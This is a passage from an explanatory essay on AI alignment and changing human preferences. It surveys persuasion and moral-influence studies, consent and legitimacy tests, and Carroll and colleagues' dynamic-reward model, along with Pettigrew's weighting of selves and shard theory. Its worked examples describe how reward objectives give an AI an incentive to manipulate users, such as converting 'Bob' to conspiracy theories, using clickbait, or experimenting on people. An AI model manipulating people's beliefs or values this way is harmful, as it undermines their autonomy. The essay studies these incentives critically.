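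The changes in attitude look mostly like changes in belief. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims closely predicted how far people moved. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it made only about 12 claims, and its advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. Someone who hears that a policy will lower rents may start to support it because they wanted lower rents all along. This fits the program's picture, in which θ stays stable while information changes. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so a machine could change what people support without having to change what they ultimately want.

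Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Between five and ten months after their conversation, 2,782 of them rated the policies a second time. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore does little lasting damage, but people may talk to an assistant every day.

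Moral judgements are closer to what θ should represent. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then tried to make participants more lenient about acts they had rated above 5 and stricter about acts they had rated below 5. Among participants it pushed in both directions, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 for acts it defended and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for acts it criticised. Two weeks later, neither average had moved back towards its starting point. Ratings did not change for acts that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot.

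A weakness of this design is that extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, which is also the direction the chatbot pushed. The acts in the neutral condition started near the middle on average, so they are a poor check on this effect. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule it out, but the sample is small. They also infer that participants were unaware of the influence because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but someone could notice the persuasion attempt and still give those ratings. Views on how severely to punish the same acts changed less consistently, so it is unclear how deeply the conversations affected anyone's values.

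Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured a preference directly and followed it over time. In two of their experiments, people chose whether to talk about an emotional experience with a person or an AI, but the researchers then assigned them a partner at random. People rated AI's support as better only if they had chosen AI, but five minutes with it made them more willing to choose AI next time, whether or not they had chosen it at first. In a separate study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations were personal.

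Some of this change may be learning. A person who expected AI to be cold and found it a patient listener has learned something about AI, as in the bandit model. Learning doesn't explain the move away from people as easily, because talking to an AI doesn't show participants how well their friends listen. Unless participants were just comparing AI with people, the conversations may have changed what they want from a listener.

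Other studies found different effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes two of them. In one, by Croes and Antheunis (2021), people's attraction to a chatbot fell over seven conversations in three weeks. In the other, 89 people used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini socially for at least ten minutes a day. Over five weeks they became more attached to it but not more dependent on it, and they came to like other people's company more. These results are compatible with the 28-day study, since someone can enjoy company more and still take their worries to a chatbot. None of these studies covers the years over which people usually change their careers, friendships or beliefs.

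### What makes a change legitimate

If some influence is unavoidable, a machine needs to distinguish acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A machine that kept everyone's preferences as they are would prevent legitimate changes, such as a prejudiced person outgrowing the prejudice.

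Consent is the most natural test of whether influence on someone's preferences is acceptable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, count influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it. If they know but do not agree, it is coercion, and if the influence is hidden, it may be manipulation. Under this test, a recommender may try to interest someone in mathematics if they ask it to. But people often cannot know what they are agreeing to, and Paul argues that nobody can when deciding whether to become a parent. Many good changes also happen without consent. A chance remark from a stranger can make someone more generous, and they would be unlikely to want to undo that change just because they hadn't agreed to it.

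Another test is whether the person changed for good reasons. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies something like it to real conversations with AI. Its guidelines do not count a change as a distortion of someone's values if the person thought about the AI's view and feels the new position is authentically theirs. They also accept changes that follow from correcting a factual mistake. But a manipulator can give good reasons. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you, truthfully, about recent crashes. And some influence seems acceptable even though it gives no reasons, such as showing graphic pictures of smoking's effects to people who already know the risks.

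Later endorsement lets people judge the result for themselves, but it isn't enough. Alice sincerely approves of her assistant's influence after that influence has removed her concern for her health. Later disapproval is no more reliable. Carroll and colleagues (2024) adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man most wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He has never acted on this ambition, and an AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life. His regret would not show that the assistant wronged him by helping him do what he most wanted.

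Asking people both before and after a change would catch more cases. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Alice's assistant would fail only the first question and the poet's only the second, and the answers alone don't show which should prevail. Platforms also profit from some changes their users would reject.

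Ammann instead judges whether a preference change is legitimate by how much the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. By this standard, the violinist who took up teaching to lose her ambition changed legitimately, and the one whose teacher wore her down did not. But it may be wise to give up the power to stop, as when someone enters a clinic for an addiction and asks the staff to keep them there for a month. Having that power may also not be enough protection, since someone watching a video feed can close it at any moment but may no longer want to once it has changed them.

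A cautious designer might let a machine influence a person's preferences only if there are good reasons for the change and the person consents to it, can stop it and later approves of it. Hardly any upbringing would meet all these conditions, since children cannot agree in advance to the values their parents teach them. A machine that followed the rule strictly would therefore have to refuse to help raise a child.

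## Whether knowing how preferences change says which ones to serve

A defender of the program can accept that machines will influence people and answer that a machine should be uncertain about how a person's preferences will change, and which of its own actions would change them, as well as about what the person wants now. It could then learn about both kinds of change. But even if Alice's assistant correctly predicts that she will stop worrying about her health by next year, it still has to decide whether to serve her current preferences or her future ones.

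Carroll and colleagues examined this decision in the 2024 paper that Alice comes from. Russell is one of its five authors, so the criticism comes from within the program. In their conference abstract, they call the current approach to alignment "ill-posed" because it leaves open whether a machine should act for people's past, present or future selves and which kinds of influence are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment, but Carroll and colleagues keep that target and ask which preferences to aim at.

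### A model in which rewards change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, transition probabilities and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- a set of states s that the world can be in;
- a set Θ of "cognitive states" θ that the person can be in;
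- a set of actions a that the machine can take;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the chance of each next state of the world and of the person;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for every θ, which gives the value of a step as a person in that cognitive state would judge it.

The person's next cognitive state can depend on the machine's action a, so the machine can change what the person wants. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, so a person in one state can judge steps that happen while they are in another. For example, a contented smoker enjoys the tenth cigarette of the day, but the same person might have judged it a disaster before they took up smoking.

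A policy is a rule for what the machine does in each situation. If one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the machine can follow it without having to choose which reward function to serve. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the DR-MDP normatively ambiguous.

They define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the machine does nothing at every step. The person may still change under that policy, and each possible sequence of their cognitive states has some probability. A policy influences the person if it alters any of those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. These definitions cover a tutor's good influence as well as a manipulator's, whether it is deliberate or a side effect. In practice, "doing nothing" is hard to define.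 For a social media feed, researchers have taken it to mean showing posts in chronological order, showing them at random, or having no platform at all.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. With that outlook, Bob gives −100 to every step in which the machine shows him conspiracy theories, even if he already believes them at that step. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives the same step +100. The case is normatively ambiguous because the original Bob wants the machine never to show him conspiracy theories, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them.

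Suppose that Bob scores each step by his preferences at the time, and that doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob. The first step of influence scores −100 and each later step scores 100, so n steps score 100(n − 2) in total. The machine therefore matches the score for doing nothing after two steps and exceeds it from the third.

We can now add the uncertainty that the program's defender asks for. Suppose the first attempt converts Bob with probability p, and the machine gives up if it fails. Over five steps, success is worth −100 + 4·100 = 300 and failure is worth −100, so the expected total is

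300p − 100(1 − p) = 400p − 100.

This is positive whenever p exceeds 0.25. Over n steps the threshold is 1/(n − 1), so a machine that interacts with Bob once a week for a year should try to convert him if the chance of success exceeds 2 per cent. Uncertainty about how Bob changes protects him only if he is very hard to persuade or the machine interacts with him only briefly.

Learning makes this worse, because the machine can learn something about Bob, and perhaps about other people like him, even from a failed attempt. It therefore has some reason to experiment on them. If it eventually learned exactly how everyone's preferences change, it could try to convert only the people it would succeed with.

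A defender may object that if Bob has always wanted to know the truth, the conspiracy theories have given him false beliefs without changing his preferences. Carroll and colleagues use θ broadly, for anything that affects how a person judges a step, including beliefs and emotions. They define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method of learning rewards would infer from that person at the time. But they agree that it would be strange to count a change of belief as a change of reward, and mention that a machine could score each step as the person would with correct beliefs. That would protect Bob if deception alone had changed him. It would not help with Parfit's would-be poet, who wants to write even if it makes him unhappy, so better information may not remove the conflict.

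### Why a long relationship increases the incentive

The result for Bob depends on numbers that the researchers chose, but they also prove a more general theorem. It covers cases in which the person has two possible outlooks, every action has a certain result, and a single action in a particular state changes the person permanently. We compare two long-run averages of reward per step. One is what some policy earns after the change, as judged by the new outlook. The other is the most that any policy can earn without the change, as judged by the old one. The theorem requires

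average after the change − best average without it > ε

for some positive number ε. If this holds, there is a length of time beyond which every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person.

The proof works because the machine takes the loss from changing someone only once, while the gain continues. If the change loses C in total and then gains g per step, the gains make up for the loss after C/g steps. With a loss of 10,000 and a gain of 1 per step, that takes 10,000 steps, so even a large loss delays the incentive without removing it. Uncertainty has the same effect: if the attempt succeeds only with probability p, the delay is about C/(p·g). The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because doing nothing restores his original outlook, but the arithmetic is similar.

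One precaution is to let the machine plan only a short way ahead. This rules out any influence that takes longer than the planning period, and makes other kinds not worth pursuing. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately and disappoints people later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will use it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Longer horizons, however, might let a recommender discover how to make people addicted. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is the best plan only when the machine plans 6 to 15 steps ahead, and another in which whether influence is best always depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

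### Eight ways to score a person who changes

Choosing a policy in an ambiguous case requires deciding which θ to use to evaluate each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide, and two further examples help distinguish them. In the first, an assistant can either motivate Parfit's would-be poet to write or leave him alone. Once he is living as a poet, he rates that life −10 per step.

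In the second example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then rates being nudged +100 and being left alone −100.

The table shows the best policy for each objective, if the interaction lasts at least three steps and Bob starts with his original outlook.

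| Objective | Bob | The poet | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: the person at each step judges that step | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| Final reward: the person at the end judges every step | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | Nudge her |
| Initial reward: the person at the start judges every step | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Leave her alone |
| Natural shifts reward: the person as they would have become without the machine judges each step | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Leave her alone |
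| Constrained real-time reward: as real-time reward, but the machine may not influence the person | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
| Myopic reward: the machine considers only the current step | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Leave her alone |
| Privileged reward: one chosen θ judges every step | Depends on the θ | Depends on the θ | Depends on the θ |
| ParetoUD: no possible θ may judge the result worse than inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

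Real-time reward can lead a machine to convert Bob, and it can also lead a machine to do something the person never wants, even though it seems reasonable to let whoever lives through a moment judge it. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who, in one cognitive state, gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Influence moves them into a second state, where they give 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. They prefer to be left alone in both states. But over five steps, leaving them alone earns 25 points, while influencing them until the last step earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85. Influence earns more because the person gives higher scores in the second state, and treating this as a gain requires assuming that 20 points in one state are worth more than 5 in the other.

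With final reward, the original Bob's objections don't count once he has changed, so converting him is optimal even over a single step. For the poet, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him, so that his old ambition returns in time for him to approve of the whole period. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

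Optimizing Bob's initial reward protects his original preferences. But if the machine first meets him as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one, and will convert him back if he recovers. The researchers call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot with the same objective would keep encouraging any unhealthy ways of thinking the patient endorsed at the first session. The objective also doesn't rule out influence, since the poet's original wish can come true only if he becomes someone who dislikes the result. Carroll and colleagues consider inverse reinforcement learning roughly similar to this objective, and an assistance game that fixed θ at the start would also judge outcomes by the person's initial preferences, even after those preferences changed.

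The natural shifts reward lets people grow up, because its standard changes as they would have changed without the machine. But it doesn't reward the machine for helping them want better things than they otherwise would have. It also fails to protect the poet from regret, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the reward scores every step by the ambitious poet's preferences.

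Constrained real-time reward rules out influence by definition, including most of what a good teacher or therapist does. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

A system with myopic reward leaves Bob alone because converting him lowers its reward by 100 on the first step, but myopic reward still allows clickbait. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last, and engineers keep retraining it on the results. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if its predictions are accurate enough, it will come to behave like a system that plans for the whole session.

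Privileged reward works well if the designers choose the right θ, such as the one a person has when calm and well informed. But the objective doesn't specify which θ to choose, and perhaps nobody is ever in the ideal state the designers have in mind. Maximising reward as judged by the chosen θ can also lead a person away from that θ, as happens to the poet if the designers privilege his ambition.

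ParetoUD, named for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, is the most cautious of the eight. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among such policies, the machine picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no alternative is better by one reward function without being worse by another. The researchers give the example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook Taylor might become would prefer cooking and the teacher would prefer teaching, but all of them agree that staying stuck is worst. The machine may therefore encourage either career, but the rule doesn't determine which, even though the choice determines who Taylor becomes.

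ParetoUD has the weakness of giving a veto to every cognitive state the machine could produce. If a machine could brainwash Diana, the brainwashed version of her could block a policy that she would welcome in every other state, even if the brainwashing never happened. Removing such versions from Θ requires judging which changes are legitimate, which the rule was meant to avoid.

These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count. But a general rule is difficult to design, because many people would want the machine to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, even though the researchers describe the two cases as mathematically identical. A rule that looks only at the reward functions and how they change can't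 treat the two cases differently. It would also have to take into account that one case is about exercise and the other about conspiracy theories, and why that matters.

### Adding the person to the state

One could make θ part of the state of the world. A single reward function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′) could then score every step, and the model with changing preferences would become an ordinary MDP.

Carroll and colleagues agree that θ can be put into the state, but someone must still decide what number R should give when the machine shows a conspiracy theory to the converted Bob. R gives 100 if it uses his current outlook, in which case the machine is maximising real-time reward, and −100 if it uses his original outlook.

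They prove more generally that for any utility function U(ξ), where ξ is a complete history of the world, the person and the machine's actions, there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same best policies. Its state records the whole history, and its reward is zero until the last step, when it is U(ξ). A fixed utility function can therefore represent a changing person if it ranges over histories, so changing preferences do not by themselves defeat expected utility theory. The difficulty for the program is that many such functions exist, and they imply opposite treatments of Bob.

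### What full knowledge leaves out

Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine knows all of the person's reward functions and exactly how its actions affect them. Real machines would have to learn this. The researchers think the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because a problem that remains under full knowledge cannot come from uncertainty about the person. If they are right, learning how preferences change does not settle which ones a machine should serve.

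The defender could instead make the machine uncertain about which outlook should count. It might put a probability of q on the tired Diana being the right judge and 1 − q on the energetic one. Over five steps, nudging her is worth −500 by the first standard and 500 by the second, and leaving her alone is worth 50 and −500. Nudging has the higher expected value if

500 − 1000q > 550q − 500,

which means that q must be below about 0.65. But the tired Diana sincerely wants to be left alone and the energetic Diana sincerely wants to be nudged, and watching either of them for longer will not reveal which of them should judge. Unless some other evidence could change q, Russell's averaging argument applies, and q works as a fixed weight that the designer chose.

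The machine's "full knowledge" is limited, however. It knows how Bob would judge each step in each cognitive state, but not necessarily how he ranks whole lives in which he changes his mind, or which changes he would accept. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model expresses preferences about influence only indirectly, when influence happens to be best under one of the person's reward functions. Russell's preferences are over complete futures, which can include changes of mind and the influence behind them, so he can deny that the machine in the paper knows everything relevant about Bob.

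### Lives that include a change of mind

Suppose Bob today rates a life in which he keeps his present outlook at 10. He rates a life in which he comes to believe in a conspiracy at 12 if he has checked the evidence and found that the conspiracy is real, and at 0 if a feed has drawn him in. A machine that served these ratings would not convert him just so that he would be satisfied later. It also would not lock in his present opinions, because he gives his highest rating to a life in which he learns that he was wrong.

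Once Bob's ranking of whole lives has settled which outcomes are good, a forecast of how his preferences might change helps the machine decide what to do. Suppose a documentary would inform Bob with probability 0.9 and draw him into the conspiracy feed with probability 0.1. Showing it is worth 0.9·12 + 0.1·0 = 10.8, which is better than leaving him alone. If the chance of informing him were only 0.8, showing it would be worth 9.6, and the machine should leave him alone.

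A ranking of whole lives can also depend on the order of events. The philosopher David Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that a life that starts badly and improves may be better than one that starts well and declines, even if their good and bad moments are equal in number and strength. None of the eight objectives can express this unless the state records the person's history.

But the converted Bob ranks whole lives too, and he may rank the one with the feed first. Using today's ranking is a richer version of initial reward. It works well for someone who leaves room for growth, but badly for a nineteen-year-old who joins a strict political movement and ranks lowest every life in which he leaves it. A machine that served his ranking would shield him from doubts he might later be glad he had. A newborn has no such ranking, and even adults may be unable to rank the lives of people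 they have not yet become.

The machine could instead serve whatever ranking the person has at each moment, and make a new plan whenever it changes. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues work out a version of this for initial reward, in which the machine replaces the starting θ with the person's current θ each time it plans. This machine leaves the original Bob alone and nudges Diana only when she is energetic. It encourages the poet until he dislikes writing, leaves him alone until his ambition returns, and then repeats the cycle. It also cannot hold people to their earlier instructions, so when Alice asks for fast food, it will disregard her earlier request that it refuse.

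### Preferences about one's own preferences

Alice's original instruction expresses a meta-preference, because it is about how far her later wishes should guide the assistant. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such preferences well known in 1971 with the example of an addict who craves a drug but wants not to want it. Russell has suggested that machines learn meta-preferences, and Carroll and colleagues say it may be useful for reward functions to evaluate the change from one θ to another.

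How a designer builds them in makes a great difference. Suppose the original Bob gives an extra −1,000 to becoming a conspiracy theorist. If the machine adds this to its real-time reward, converting him over n steps is worth

−1,000 − 100 + 100(n − 1) = 100n − 1,200.

The machine will now convert him if it has at least 13 steps, instead of at least 3. Any fixed penalty only raises this minimum, for the same reason as in the theorem.

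Bob could make the penalty grow with the length of the relationship. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, in which people misreport how strongly they feel to win. The converted Bob could respond by raising his own numbers, the original Bob could raise his again, and they would never reach a stable result.

It would be safer to treat Bob's meta-preference as a limit on what the machine may do, whatever the later gain. He might forbid it to change his political views except by giving him accurate information he asked for. Such a limit respects more of his wishes than inaction does, because he can invite some kinds of influence and refuse others. It also lets people protect a future self from a present temptation, as Alice tried to do. The machine would still need to recognise when it was breaking the limit, which is difficult if it cannot predict how an article or a conversation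 will affect him.

People reveal some meta-preferences in their behaviour, so Russell's third principle can apply to them. Someone who deletes a gambling app, or gives a friend their cigarettes and asks not to have them back, shows that they do not want their later wishes to be followed. Economists have studied such self-control since at least the 1950s, but according to Carroll and colleagues, most of that work considers cases where the right course is clear. A gambler who deletes the app on Monday and reinstalls it on Friday gives the machine conflicting evidence about what they want. We tend to trust Monday's choice because we already believe that gambling is bad for people, and the two actions alone would not justify favouring it.

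Meta-preferences can change too. The economist David George, in *Preference Pollution* (2001), used them as a standard of welfare and argued that most changes of preference leave them unchanged. If so, a machine could often appeal to a meta-preference that stayed the same while the person's tastes changed. George's argument works for many advertisements, which can make people want sweets without making them want to want sweets. It is less reassuring about a machine that talks to someone every day. When Alice's assistant removes her worry about food, it also removes her reason for wanting the assistant to refuse her.

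### Weighing past, present and future selves

For the problem of deciding on behalf of someone whose preferences change, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* refers to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew treats a decision as one that a person makes for all their selves, and gives each self a weight. As Carroll and colleagues describe the theory, a person's values at one time form a local utility function, and the person should choose by a global one that combines them:

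V(o) = α₁·u₁(o) + α₂·u₂(o) + … ,

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the local utilities of the past, present and future selves, the α's are their weights and o is an outcome. The person then picks the option with the highest expected V.

This is the most promising answer for the program because it keeps expected utility while accepting that preferences change. It can allow for uncertainty about which selves will exist and what weights the person will use later. It also avoids an all-or-nothing choice between selves. A woman who wanted to be an astronaut at eight can give that wish almost no weight and, when deciding how much to save, give much more weight to what she will want at sixty.

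Suppose the poet gives his present self a weight of α and his later self the rest. His present self gives 8 to a life of writing and 4 to a life without it. If he writes, his later self will give that life only 1, and if he doesn't, his later self will agree with the 4. Writing is better when

8α + 1·(1 − α) > 4,

that is, when α is above 3/7, or about 0.43. At equal weights he should write, and the later self's regret counts against the decision without vetoing it.

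The machine still has an incentive to influence people. Suppose Bob's original self has a weight of α and his self after the machine has acted has a weight of 1 − α. Over five steps, turning him into a conspiracy theorist is worth −500 to his original self and 500 to his later self, and leaving him alone is worth 0 to both. The machine should therefore convert him if α is below 0.5. Diana's numbers are the same except that leaving her alone is worth 50 rather than 0, so the machine should nudge her off the couch if α is below 0.45. Many people would want the machine to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no single weight produces both results. At 0.6 it leaves both of them alone, and at 0.4 it influences both.

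The weights could depend on how each self came about, so that a self produced by manipulation gets no weight. That would treat Bob and Diana differently, but it requires a test for whether a change is legitimate, and the weighted sum doesn't supply one.

L. A. Paul was not convinced by Pettigrew's theory. Carroll and colleagues think it is a significant step forward but raise two difficulties about where the weights come from. First, a person's local utility may already reflect their view of their future selves. The original Bob assigns −100 to being shown conspiracy theories as a believer, partly because he cares little about that believer's happiness. If he also gives the believer a low weight, he counts the same attitude twice.

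People who reassess their weights at every decision may also make inconsistent plans. The poet might give up a good job to write because he gives his present self a weight of 0.5. Five years later he regrets the choice, gives most of the weight to the self he is then, and stops writing. He now has neither the job nor the poetry, although he followed his weights both times. A machine could avoid this by keeping to the weights he had at the start, but this would again let his earliest self decide.

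Behaviour can reveal something about a person's weights. How much someone saves for old age, or whether they take a dull job now to have a better career later, shows how far they will give up what they want today. But the same choice is consistent with many weights. If the poet declines to write, he may give his present self a weight of 0.4 and expect a rating of 1 from his later self, or he may give his present self a weight of 0.6 and expect a rating of −3. In the second case, writing is worth 0.6·8 − 0.4·3 = 3.6, still less than 4. Asking what he expects would help to separate these explanations but, as with the two countries, would not fix the scale for comparing the utilities.

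A defender can answer that the machine needs only the combined ranking V, not the separate weights and utilities, and that the poet's choices are evidence about V. This is a fair answer for any one moment. But suppose that at twenty-five his choices show that he would accept later regret in order to write, and at forty they show that he gives his youthful ambition almost no weight. Even if the machine had learned both rankings perfectly, it would need a further set of weights to combine them, and his choices at either age reveal only how he weighed his selves at that age.

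## Shard theory and values as learned, context-bound habits

In Pettigrew's theory, a person's preferences can change over the years, but the person has a single utility function at any one time. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) question even that in *Shard Theory*, a series of twelve essays. They argue that human values are learned influences on decisions, which they call shards, each active only in certain contexts. At the time, Quintin Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University and Alex Turner was a postdoc at CHAI, which posted a summary of their main essay on its news page.

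### From inborn rewards to shards

The theory starts with a few inborn rewards, such as a sweet taste or a smiling face. Pope and Turner think that genes can build circuits that respond to these simple signals, but cannot directly build in a value like friendship. A child learns the concept of a friend, and genes do not fix where in the brain that concept ends up, so no inborn circuit can connect to it. On this account, most of the brain starts with little information about how to behave. It learns to predict what the senses will register next and strengthens whatever thoughts and actions have led to reward.

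CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* uses friendship as its example. Suppose a boy called Leo tells a joke and his friend smiles. The smile activates Leo's reward circuits, and his brain strengthens the thoughts that came just before the reward, such as the idea of telling a joke or the decision to visit, in a process called credit assignment. After this happens enough times, having his friend nearby makes Leo more likely to think of spending time together. He now has a friendship shard, which affects his decisions without estimating how much reward they will bring. He develops a food shard from sweet things in the same way.

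Shards can respond to ideas as well as sights. In Pope and Turner's example, a baby who enjoys juice first learns to grab a pouch within reach, and later learns to work out where one might be.

Years later, Leo has arranged to meet his friend at a café, and there is a bakery on the way. He can go straight to the café, or stop for a pastry and keep his friend waiting. Suppose we could measure how strongly each shard influences his choice.

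| Situation | Friendship shard, towards going straight there | Food shard, towards stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, reading his friend's message | 3 | 1 | He plans to go straight there |
| Outside the bakery | 2 | 4 | He stops |
| Outside the bakery, with his friend on the phone | 5 | 4 | He walks on |

Pope and Turner describe this as bidding, in which each active shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely. The pastry and the delay are the same in every row, and Leo has learned nothing new about either. His choice changes because the situations activate his shards to different degrees.

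Reflection works by the same mechanism. In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Pope explains that the context for a shard can be the person's own train of thought. Someone who notices that they are thinking rudely may start to think more kindly. When Leo sits at home and considers what sort of friend he wants to be, he may decide to take a street with no bakery. Pope gives the same explanation for why a dieter keeps Oreos out of sight. The shards active while the dieter is planning favour a different future from those activated by seeing a biscuit.

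### What the theory denies

According to shard theory, reward shapes people's values but is not itself what they value. Pope compares it to a chisel. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (Bose, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own reward circuits. They pressed it until they were exhausted and ignored food even when starving. People who hear about this rarely want the same stimulation, although they would expect it to be intensely rewarding. On Pope and Turner's account, the stimulation had strengthened the rats' habit of pressing the lever. Someone who has only read about the experiment has no such habit, but does have shards for friends, work and food, which all count against a life spent pressing a lever. A person addicted to a drug is in a position more like the rats'.

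A commenter on Bose's essay, who reports a 23-year career in computational cognitive neuroscience, thinks this is true only of simple learners, and that a more sophisticated one could work out what its reward is and pursue it deliberately. But people can work this out too, and most do not want the electrode, so the human evidence seems to favour Pope and Turner on this point.

The theory also denies that one function over outcomes drives a person's choices. It allows that people plan, care about things other than their own feelings, and can rank outcomes when asked. Russell could say that Leo has a stable preference between the pastry and being on time, and sometimes fails to act on it. Pope and Turner's theory doesn't require any such preference underlying the shards. Leo's plan at home also comes from shards, though perhaps from more abstract ones that are active in more situations.

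### What a context-free θ would miss

The basic assistance game applies one payoff function in every context unless the designers make the context part of the state. Suppose a machine records whether Leo goes straight to the café or stops, but not where he was when he decided. Let his choices follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so that a difference of 2 between the shards makes him take the favoured option about 88 per cent of the time. At home he favours going straight there, and outside the bakery he favours stopping. If the machine records equal numbers of decisions from the two places, it will find an even split and infer that he is indifferent. It will then predict a 50 per cent chance of stopping in either place, when the true chance is about 12 per cent at home and 88 per cent outside the bakery.

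If the machine only observes Leo outside the bakery, it will conclude that he would rather have a pastry than be on time. Watching him there a thousand more times would make it more confident, because its model is misspecified and includes no hypothesis in which his preference depends on where he is.

A machine could also influence Leo without changing any of his habits. It could suggest the route past the bakery, which would activate a shard he already has. Carroll and colleagues use θ broadly enough to count this as influence, but a company that checked only for lasting changes in its users' tastes would miss it.

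Pope's own proposal departs much further from Russell's. He would rather have an AI form values through a process like the one that forms human values than have it infer human values from outside. He compares this to reproducing a painting. A photograph very accurately copies what the camera records, but a painter's copy may also preserve the texture of the brushwork, which nobody thought to measure. A shared learning process might likewise preserve parts of human values that nobody knew how to specify. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' objection to inverse reinforcement learning applies here too, since a machine that formed a coffee-drinker's values might want coffee for itself. Pope also acknowledges that some people are evil, so a human-like process does not guarantee good values.

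### Evidence from genes and the brain

Genes seem to have more to do with people's values than the theory's starting point suggests. Polderman and colleagues combined results for 17,804 traits in *Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits based on fifty years of twin studies* (2015). They found an average heritability of 49 per cent, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about half of the differences between people in a population. Estimates for political values are around 40 per cent, and growing up in the same family usually accounts for much less.

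But genes can affect what people learn without specifying it. Mathematical ability is heritable, even though the genome doesn't contain algebra. If smiles are more rewarding to one baby than to another, the two may grow up with friendship shards of different strengths, and part of that difference will show up as genetic in a twin study. The small effect of a shared family is harder for Pope and Turner to explain, because siblings in the same home receive many of the same rewards. They could answer that siblings still have different friends and teachers. But Pope also argues that values form reliably despite large differences in experience, noting that blind and sighted people have much the same morals. A larger inborn contribution would explain this consistency at least as well as his theory does.

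The assistance game does not depend much on where values come from. An inborn fear of heights depends on context as much as an acquired taste for pastries does. The genetic findings therefore count against Pope and Turner's account of how values form, but not against their claim that values depend on context.

Bose's criticism concerns deliberate control. She cites an experiment by Anderson and colleagues (2016) in which colours that had earned people money later caught their attention, especially in people who released more dopamine. This fits the theory well, but people can also direct their attention according to their goals, and a separate brain network seems to be involved when they do. Someone who reaches for a carton of juice in the office fridge may remember that it belongs to a colleague and put it back. Bose adds that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans probably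 come from what others have told or shown them, not from their own rewards. That is closer to Russell's suggestion that children adopt preferences that would explain the behaviour of the people around them.

AXRP host Daniel Filan offered himself as an example of such control. He is a vegan, and when he sees meat on a menu, he passes over it on principle, not because he dislikes the taste. Pope replied that this is unusual, and that people may learn a liking for consistency that leads some to extend their moral principles to animals. This explanation is possible, but Pope gave it only after hearing the example.

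Top-down control helps the case for a utility function only if the goals directing that control form a consistent ranking, which Bose does not claim. She thinks conscious thought interrupts people's habits only occasionally and often fails to override them. She observes that if a plan to be healthy always overrode a craving, nobody would need to go on a diet.

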